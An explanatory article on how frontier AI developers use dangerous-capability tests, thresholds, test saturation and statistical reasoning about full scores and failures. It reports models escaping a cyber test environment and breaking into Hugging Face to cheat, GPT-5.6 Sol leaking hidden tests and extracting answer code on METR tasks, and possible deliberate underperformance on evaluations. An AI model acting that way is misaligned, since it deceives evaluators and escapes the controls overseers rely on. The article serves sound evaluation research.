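# What follows when an AI model saturates the hardest available dangerous-capability tests

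## Dangerous-capability tests, thresholds and saturation

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system without human help. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, run these tests during development and before release. They compare the results with thresholds, the capability levels at which each company's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The safeguards include filters on what the model will answer, limits on who can use it, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

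Comparing a model's ability with a threshold is fairly simple while the model fails a good share of the tasks, but harder once it stops failing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws. The model's real ability could therefore lie anywhere above the level of the hardest task. Whether it also lies above the threshold is a separate question, and people disagree about how to settle it.

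### What the tests contain

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how developers test for dangerous capabilities. They assemble a suite of tasks that represent the capabilities a misuser would need, then try to make the model score highly on it. Testers want to know the most that someone could get out of the model, so they give it tools, extra computing time and good instructions, a practice specialists call elicitation.

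Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe or simpler substitutes for the dangerous activity that the threshold describes. Examples include growing a harmless organism instead of a pathogen and attacking a copy of a network instead of a live one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories, classified networks or real crises, and that after recent failures of containment they should not. Cyber tests come closer to the real activity than most. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them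 cheat on the test.

A proxy can make a model look safer than it is, because a determined attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. Shah and colleagues raise this difference in effort as a problem for what they call the naive argument, that if the testers cannot cause proxy harm with a model, outsiders cannot cause actual harm with it. A proxy can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it leaves out obstacles such as scarce materials, the need for hands-on skill and defenders who fight back.

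Tests also differ in difficulty and cost, and developers tend to work upwards through them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025):

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one on standard benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe to release, the developer can usually stop there.
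- A bottleneck assessment looks for one specific capability that experts think stands between an attacker and success, for instance the laboratory skills that a novice lacks.
- A threat simulation has people work through a long stretch of the attack in safe form, some with the model and some without, and measures the difference. That difference is the uplift: how much better a person does with the model than with other resources such as the internet.

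The Forum concedes that the border between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations is blurry and that real assessments often run in parallel. Still, for any domain and date there is a hardest set of tasks that a developer can run, and that set is the top tier. It may be a full threat simulation, or a list of multiple-choice questions if nobody has built anything better.

### How three developers word their thresholds

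The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. In 2025 the policy used Capability Thresholds, each tied to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level Standard. A typical threshold in such frameworks, quoted by the Forum, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and one for dramatically accelerating the rate at which AI systems scale up. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to keep a model on baseline protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far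 away" from the thresholds. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections without having determined that the model needed them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, and has since revised two thresholds, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). One threshold concerns AI that compresses two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.1, released in April, specifies that this means aggregate progress in the capabilities of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.3, released in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat Anthropic has in mind. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

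OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. In OpenAI's summary, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. The framework words these levels differently for each area of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Critical capability requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

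These levels come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page, which is weak evidence that version 2 is still in force.

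**Google DeepMind.** Google's term is Critical Capability Level, or CCL. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 of April, derives each CCL by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and asking what minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. The CCLs for misuse are:

- CBRN: the model gives low- to medium-resourced actors enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale".
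- Cyber: the model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to do the same.
- Harmful manipulation (which Google labels exploratory): the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, again with severe expected harm.

Two further CCLs concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost.

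The April 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The level for stealth and situational awareness is unusual because its definition includes uncertainty. A model reaches it when its abilities are such that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

These thresholds describe people, targets and consequences rather than test scores, so somebody has to argue that a given score on a given set of tasks corresponds to them. For some thresholds the link is fairly direct. For example, a test can check whether a model finds unknown flaws in hardened software. Almost no task could test for Google's acceleration level, because it is worded as something that has already happened in the world, so Google says it may use information about its own research progress alongside tests.

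### Warning, ruling out and ruling in

Developers use dangerous-capability tests for three jobs, and each job needs different tasks.

One use of dangerous-capability tests is early warning, for which a developer wants tasks on which scores start to climb well before a model reaches the threshold. These tasks can be cheap and unrealistic, because a false alarm only leads the developer to examine the model more closely.

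Evaluators can also use tests to rule a threshold out, that is, to conclude from evidence that a model is below it. This needs tasks that any model above the threshold would pass, so that a model that fails them after a serious attempt at elicitation must be below it. Weak elicitation can underestimate what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several tries, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

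To rule a threshold in, or conclude that a model has reached it, the developer needs tasks that a model below the threshold would fail. These tasks have to resemble the dangerous activity closely, which makes them slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe to run.

For 25 days, OpenAI had neither ruled out nor ruled in Critical cyber capability for Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule the capability out, and on 1 September it said that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI says its conclusion rests on all the evidence together. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would not have been enough on its own, because the benchmark uses known flaws and the threshold requires unknown ones. The evidence that fits the threshold's wording came from expert-led work in which Astra found new vulnerabilities in a hardened browser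 and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Ruling out has had the most practical weight, because a widely used argument for releasing models depends on it. This is the inability argument: the model is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful thing. Shah and colleagues list it as one of two kinds of safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) against misuse. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

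1. Causing the harm with the model's help requires the model to have a certain capability.
2. A model with that capability would score above some mark on the tests.
3. The testers got out of the model about as much as a real attacker could.
4. The model scored below the mark.
5. So the model lacks the capability, and needs no special safeguards against this harm.

A developer who can establish step 5 does not have to show that its safeguards work. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk for this reason. When a model scores at the top of the tests, step 4 is false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The model may still lack the capability, but the developer must either show this another way or make the other kind of safety case, in which testers attack the safeguards and find that they work.

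### One ladder in biology

Biology provides the clearest example of test tasks that are useful for one purpose but not for another. These tasks range from written questions about relevant knowledge, to troubleshooting or writing laboratory protocols, to supervised work in a real laboratory.

Benchmarks such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on knowledge that may interest malicious actors, cover the bottom rung. On the middle rung, according to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models) reported in 2025 that models outperformed experts on certain troubleshooting tasks. One study found a large effect, with non-experts who used a frontier model having 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are not the same as probabilities. If, for illustration,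 one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about one in three succeeded with the model.

At the highest level of testing, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. This does not prove that the effect was zero, and because the trial used models from mid-2025, it is weak evidence about a model released a year later. Still, the trial does not support treating the protocol results as proof that novices could now do the work.

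A developer that has only knowledge and troubleshooting tests gets a good early warning, because scores on both rise before practical help becomes decisive. For a while, it can also rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, because a model that cannot explain a protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through one. But these tests can never show that a model has crossed the threshold, because a model with perfect scores on both might make novices dangerous, or its users might still ruin their cultures.

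### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Developers do not test continuously and safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waited for a model to reach a threshold before acting would be too late. Google therefore sets an alert threshold below the CCL. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is called the safety buffer.

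Suppose a developer judges that a CCL corresponds to 80% on some set of tasks, and that scores rise by about 15 points between one assessment and the next. The alert mark can then be no higher than 65%, and should be lower still to allow for imperfect elicitation. If progress doubles to 30 points per interval, the mark has to come down to 50% or the developer has to test twice as often. (The numbers are invented, but Google names both responses: adjust the alert threshold, or test more frequently.)

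Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. Anthropic's first policy set it at a sixfold increase in scale, but a year later the company reported that its techniques could not give confident predictions across an increase of that size. In one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL and prepare a response. The alert alone does not establish that the model has reached the CCL. If the model is still distant from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold. If the threshold is a test score, this would normally mean raising it, which is possible only if there are harder tasks. Google can also use expert judgement, so the system still works when a model reaches the top of the scale, but it loses the part that anyone can check against a number.

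### What saturation is

A test is saturated by a model when the model's score is so near the maximum attainable that the test can no longer distinguish it from a more capable one. In symbols, let $s(c)$ be the average score of a model with capability $c$, let $s_{\max}$ be the highest score that any model could get on the test as it stands, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest difference in scores that the testers can reliably detect. The test is saturated at $c$ when

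$$s_{\max} - s(c) < \varepsilon.$$

However much more capable the next model is, its score cannot rise by a detectable amount.

A model can score high on a test without saturating it. If a model gets 85%, the best result so far, on a test where a better model would get 95%, the test can still distinguish between them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers to choose benchmarks that distinguish between models, whatever the absolute score.

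Saturating a test is also different from passing a preset mark. If the alert mark is 50% and a model scores 60%, the model has passed the mark, but most of the scale above it is still informative.

The definition includes the word "attainable" because tests contain mistakes. If four of 40 tasks have wrong answer keys, so that correct work gets no credit, the highest attainable score is 90%. A model that scores 36 out of 40 has then saturated the test, even though it appears to have room to improve. If the developer had set the pass mark at 95%, no model could reach it, and the test would never trigger a warning. Refusals can create a similar false ceiling. A model that declines a tenth of the questions on safety grounds also cannot score above 90%, so its score reflects its willingness to answer as much as its ability. This ceiling comes from how the testers ran the model, and they can remove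 it by testing a version that does not refuse.

A model can also get a perfect score by recalling answers it saw in training. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried about this problem, known as contamination, and built an internal version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

Saturation in the lower tiers is routine, and developers respond by moving to harder tasks. The difficulty arises when the saturated tests are the top tier and the developer still has to make a determination, its formal finding on whether the model has reached the threshold. Four conclusions are then on offer:

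- The result is inconclusive, and leaves open on which side of the threshold the model lies.
- The developer should presume that the model has reached the threshold, and apply the stronger safeguards until evidence shows otherwise, without claiming that it has.
- Someone must build harder tests, ones the model could fail, before the developer makes any determination.
- The developer can rule the threshold out on other evidence, such as expert judgement or experience of the model in use.

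## What a full score says about how capable a model is

A developer whose model has passed every task in the top tier knows that the model is capable, but must work out how capable before choosing among these four conclusions. Exam boards have the same problem with candidates who get every question right. The Rasch model, one of the simplest statistical tools for analysing exams, shows why this problem arises.

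### A floor without a ceiling

The Rasch model puts test-takers and tasks on a single scale. A test-taker of ability $a$ passes a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

A test-taker's chance of passing depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability is two points above difficulty, and to 99.3% when it is five points above.

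Suppose an AI model attempts five tasks, each of difficulty 3, and passes them all. If the attempts are independent, the likelihood of that result is the chance of passing one task, raised to the fifth power:

| Ability | Chance of passing one task | Likelihood of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

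Statisticians normally estimate ability by picking the value with the highest likelihood. When a model gets a full score, there is no such value, because a higher ability always fits the score slightly better.

A full score gives a lower bound on the model's ability. A model with an ability below about 3.2 would pass all five tasks less than 5% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident that the ability is at least 3.2. The score gives no upper bound, because a very able model would be expected to pass every task.

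If the model fails one of the five tasks, the likelihood instead peaks at an ability of 4.4. Abilities above about 7.6 become implausible, because a model that good would get a full score more than 95% of the time.

Adding tasks of the same difficulty raises only the floor. If the model passes 50 tasks of difficulty 3, the floor rises to about 5.8, but there is still no ceiling. The testers can set a ceiling only with tasks that the model fails. Five failures at difficulty 8 would put the ceiling at about 7.8.

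Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model completes a task, this conclusively shows it can do at least that much. Security measures therefore have to guard against at least the demonstrated capability, but evaluators cannot tell how much further the measures need to go. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which builds a mathematical model of testing over time, likewise treats the information from such tests as an estimate of a lower bound.

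A full score sets a minimum only for the ability that the tasks measure. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. This prediction does not extend to real attacks, which are not drawn from the set.

Whether a full score shows that a model has reached the threshold therefore depends on how high the threshold is. In the example, five passes at difficulty 3 are enough to show that the model has reached a threshold equivalent to an ability of 2, but the model could be above or below a threshold equivalent to 6.

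### METR's estimates near the top of its task suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has publicly encountered this problem. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task each model can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

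The statistics are close to the Rasch model. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the model's time horizon, so $\log t$ serves as the difficulty and $\log h$ as the ability. The extra term $\beta$ allows the probability of success to fall faster with task length for some models than for others.

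In December 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker with an estimated time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes (95% confidence interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). AIgazine reported the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR then corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours and the top of the interval to about 60. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

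The intervals widened to tens of hours because the suite has few long tasks. Its roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. In January, METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which temporarily tightened the upper bounds.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its own tasks and recomputing the horizon for each one. When a model fails only a few long tasks, some samples leave out most of those failures and give a much higher estimate. METR warned in January that a time horizon "is not precise" and that readers should take the error bars seriously.

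The intervals for these models have an upper limit only because none of the models passed every task. But a limit of 55 or 60 hours is well beyond the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The limit is slightly lower for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview has the longer estimated horizon, and this doesn't mean that the stronger model's ability is more firmly capped.

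METR's March note shows how much assumptions affect estimates near the top of the test's range. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one, lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed the 50% line sooner. Removing the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because that removed a few long research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. The note reports that reasonable choices mostly lowered the estimate but kept it inside the interval, and treats the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistics.

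The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There are no data for converting human time to difficulty beyond the longest tasks.

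Later estimates have been no more reliable. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, and METR considered none of them robust. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

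Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Models failed some of these, including one that required them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Failures like this make it possible again to set an upper limit on what models can do, but this limit applies to research judgement and may have little to do with how long a coding task they can finish.

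### How far saturation should move the probability

Even without a ceiling, a full score can raise the probability that a model is above the threshold. The size of the increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a full score is if the model is above the threshold than if it is below.

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its new model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold. The model would have a 98% chance of saturating the test if it is above the threshold and a 50% chance if it is below.

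Of 1,000 models in this position, 100 would be above the threshold, and 98 of those would saturate the test. The other 900 would be below the threshold, and 450 of those would also saturate it. So 548 models would get a full score, and 98 of them, or 18%, would be above the threshold. A full score nearly doubles the probability that a model is above the threshold, from 10% to 18%, but the model is still probably below it.

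If only 5% of the models below the threshold get a full score, that is 45 models instead of 450. Then 98 of the 143 models with a full score are above the threshold, or 69%, so a model with a full score has probably crossed it.

| Share of models below the threshold that saturate the test | Likelihood ratio of saturation | Probability of being above, after saturation | Probability of being above, after falling short |
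|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.03 | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 19.6 | 69% | 0.2% |

In the 50% case, falling short is much stronger evidence than saturating, as one would expect of a test built to rule out a capability. A full score raises the probability that a model is above the threshold from 10% to 18%, while falling short lowers it to 0.4%, because only 2 of the 452 models that fall short are above the threshold.

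Saturation is therefore evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, as long as models above the threshold saturate the test more often than models below it. The probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the original 10%. If a lower score would have reduced the probability, a full score must raise it. A developer that would have cited a lower score as reassurance cannot consistently treat a full score as no evidence, though it could fairly call the evidence weak in the 50% case.

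What a full score shows depends heavily on how often models below the threshold also pass, and nobody can look up that rate. To measure it, testers would need a set of recent models that they knew from other evidence to be below the threshold. Models from 2023 were mostly too weak to be a useful comparison. Two people can therefore agree on a model's score and on the definition of the threshold but disagree about whether the model has probably crossed it, because one thinks half of the models below the threshold would pass and the other thinks very few would.

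The probability that a model with a full score is above a capability threshold depends partly on the difficulty of the tasks. In the Rasch model, the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. Suppose the threshold is at an ability of 6, and the developer's model has a 10% chance of having an ability of 8 and a 90% chance of having an ability of 5. On five tasks of difficulty 3, it would get a full score 97% of the time if its ability were 8 and 53% of the time if its ability were 5. A full score would raise the probability that the model is above the threshold from 10% to 17%, and anything less would lower it to 0.8%.

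If the five tasks are harder, with a difficulty of 6, the weaker model gets a full score only about once in 700 attempts, and the stronger one 53% of the time. A full score now raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 98%. Falling short lowers it only to 5%, which is less reassuring than with the easier tasks, because a dangerous model would often fail at least one task. Raising only the difficulty has made the test better at showing that a model has reached the threshold, but worse at showing that it hasn't.

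The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. On this view, much of that confidence should be gone by the time a model saturates the test, and a developer that stays fully confident up to 95% and drops that confidence only at 100% has updated too late.

### A test that every new model passes

When nearly all new models pass a test, another pass is weak evidence that a model is above the threshold. In the top row of the table, 95% of models below the threshold saturate the test, so a full score leaves the probability that a model is above it within a fraction of a point of 10%. The developer could have predicted the full score without running the test, because the model would almost certainly have got one whether it was above or below the threshold.

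Suppose a developer's last model saturated the test, and later evidence convinced everyone that it was below the threshold. That model shows that a model below the threshold can get a full score. Its successor will almost certainly be at least as capable, so it will get a full score too, whether or not it has crossed the threshold. The successor may well be more likely to have crossed than its predecessor was, but the evidence for that would come from the general pace of progress or from how the model performs on something else.

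The same reasoning limits what a developer can learn from running several saturated tests. If two tests each had a likelihood ratio of 1.96 and their results were independent, full scores on both would raise the probability from 10% to 30%. But if the tests share a weakness, for example because both ask only for written answers about laboratory work, the harmless models that pass one will mostly pass the other. In the extreme case where every model that passes the first test also passes the second, the second full score leaves the probability at 18%.

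A developer also learns less than it might expect from a failure on a routine test. In the top row, falling short lowers the probability only to 4%. In practice, testers would first suspect a broken tool or a refusal, because recent models on both sides of the threshold normally pass.

### Concluding from failures that a capability is absent

A full score shows what a model can do, but testers have to guess at its limits. They have the opposite problem when a model fails every attempt, because they want to conclude that it cannot do the task, or at least almost never will.

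*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the question in its title as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator picks an unacceptable success rate $p_0$, runs $n$ independent trials, and uses the number of successes to decide whether to conclude that the true success rate is below $p_0$.

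When there are no successes, the calculation is short. A model that succeeds at a rate of $p_0$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p_0)^n$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, this has to be at most 0.05:

| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials an evaluator needs to rule out a given success rate is about three divided by that rate, provided no trial succeeds. If one trial succeeds, the evaluator needs more trials, 473 in total to rule out a 1% rate.

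Testing for several dangers at once also requires more trials, because each test has its own chance of a wrong all-clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include standard corrections for this. Under the simplest, an evaluator who checks ten capabilities and wants to keep the overall chance of a wrong all-clear to 5% has to hold each one to 0.5%. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 straight failures per capability. They also suggest assessing the evidence after every trial and stopping as soon as it is strong enough, which takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

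Applying these methods to published results shows that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials to support their negative claims. A model that succeeds at a hacking task 9% of the time could still fail thirty attempts in a row.

Whether a 9% success rate is dangerous depends on the attacker. Someone who has only one chance may not bother with such a model, but someone who can run it cheaply and see at once whether an attack worked will keep trying. Even at a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. For automated cyberattacks, a useful upper bound on the success rate may therefore have to be far below 1%, which takes proportionally more test trials to establish.

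When successes are very rare, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this number for red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur compares the possibility that a model produces harm at a given rate with the possibility that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 138 harmless responses in a row are enough to halve the odds that it is the true rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 are too few.

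Barnett and Thiergart hold that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing. Kaur's conclusion is more favourable to testing, with the strength of the evidence depending on the harm rate. At a rate of 1%, finding no harm in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as observing one harm, because harm that common should have turned up. Kaur's arithmetic seems right, but it assumes that the testers' attempts resemble the ones that matter, and Barnett and Thiergart's doubt is mostly about that assumption.

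The trials also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one task are not. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. So 300 failures on one task mostly show that the model cannot do that task, and are weak evidence about other tasks. To make a claim about a whole kind of attack, an evaluator needs many different tasks, and usually has far fewer than 300.

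### Weak elicitation can hide ability but cannot create it

Running more trials does not make up for a poor set-up. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its steps), the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. More trials with the original set-up would have measured the 5% more precisely, but would not have shown what an attacker with better scaffolding could do.

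A statistical bound therefore applies to the model as the testers ran it, and it holds for an attacker only if the testers got at least as much capability out of the model as the attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle for misuse, for instance if the testers can train the model specifically for the dangerous task and the attackers cannot. They think this is harder to achieve for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. It might also underperform on the tests on purpose.

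None of these problems can make a model succeed at a task it is incapable of. A model that writes a working exploit despite poor instructions and clumsy tools is capable of writing one. Deliberate underperformance, too, can only lower scores. The success must be genuine, however, and not the result of a lucky guess, a memorised answer or cheating. Luck is the easiest of these to deal with, since the testers can ask the model to repeat the task. In Kaur's terms, if a procedure would produce a false success 5% of the time, a reproduced success is 20 times more probable from a capable model than from an incapable one. When successes are rare, a failure is almost as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one, however many trials the testers run.

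Poor elicitation changes what falling short means more than what a full score means. In the earlier example, half of the models below the threshold saturate the test. If elicitation fails one time in five because of testers' mistakes, so that the model falls short whatever its ability, full scores become rarer by the same proportion on both sides of the threshold. A full score therefore still means an 18% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. But the chance that a model that falls short is above the threshold rises from 0.4% to 4%, because some dangerous models now fall short through the testers' mistakes.

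## The argument that a saturated top tier is inconclusive

When a model gets a full score on the hardest tests available, its developer can no longer cite those tests as evidence that it is below the threshold. Some people add that the score does not show that the model is above the threshold either. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A full score may not show that the model has the ability the test was meant to measure.
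2. Even if the model has that ability, the ability may not amount to the capability that the threshold describes.
3. So a full score does not establish that the model has reached the threshold. Since the model passed, the test cannot establish that it hasn't, either.

Either doubt is enough to stop a developer from treating the score as proof, though the two call for different remedies. Testers can correct a misleading score by repairing the test and running it again, but even a flawless run can't show that a model has the threshold capability if the tested ability falls short of it.

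### Misleading full scores

Contamination is the most familiar way for a model to get full marks without having the ability being tested. The usual check is to write new tasks of the same kind, as OpenAI did for Astra, and compare the scores. If a model gets 100% on the published tasks and 65% on equally difficult new ones, it probably remembered many of the published answers. If it does equally well on both, memory is unlikely to explain its score.

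Faulty tasks can also inflate a score. The right answer to a multiple-choice question may be noticeably longer than the wrong ones, or an automatic marker may accept a program that would fail in real use. If eight of 40 questions have faults like these, a model that knows only the other 32 answers can still score 100%. Testers can look for such faults by giving the questions to people with no training in the subject. If these people also pick the right answers, the questions don't measure knowledge of the subject.

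Cheating is harder to deal with, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding.

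METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

Counting the attempts as either failures or successes requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving them out is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a very capable model. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

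Even a modest amount of undetected cheating makes a full score much weaker evidence that a model is above the threshold. In the earlier example, 5% of models below the threshold saturated the test, and a full score raised the probability that a model was above it from 10% to 69%. Suppose that a fifth of the models that would otherwise have fallen short can cheat their way to full marks undetected. Of 1,000 models, 216 of the 900 below the threshold would then get a full score, up from 45, and about 98 of the 100 above it still would. A full score would raise the probability only to 31%.

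How much cheating matters also depends on what the test is for. A model that steals the answer to a long programming task has not shown that it can do the task. But a model that breaks into the marking system of a cybersecurity test demonstrates the ability being tested. Cheating made the scores of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face meaningless, but the break-in was itself strong evidence that they could hack.

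Testers can reduce all these doubts by reading the records of what the model did, writing new tasks and checking whether the model can repeat its successes. If the full score holds up, anyone who still calls it inconclusive has to argue that the tested ability isn't enough to meet the threshold.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who works on biological risk, pointed out before most biology tests saturated that they work in only one direction. A model that fails is probably safe, but a model that succeeds has not been shown to be dangerous. Someone can always point to a further obstacle between the test and a real attack:

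| What the model can do | Remaining objection |
|---|---|
| Recall facts about biology | Anyone could look these up. |
| Answer hard questions that a web search won't settle | Laboratory work also requires detailed plans, adapted to a particular laboratory. |
| Troubleshoot an expert's failed experiment | A novice may not know what to ask, or may lack the practical skill to use the answer. |
| Help novices complete tasks in a laboratory | An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and equipment. |

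Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in the think tank's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra adds that the risk of the whole sequence is very hard to test.

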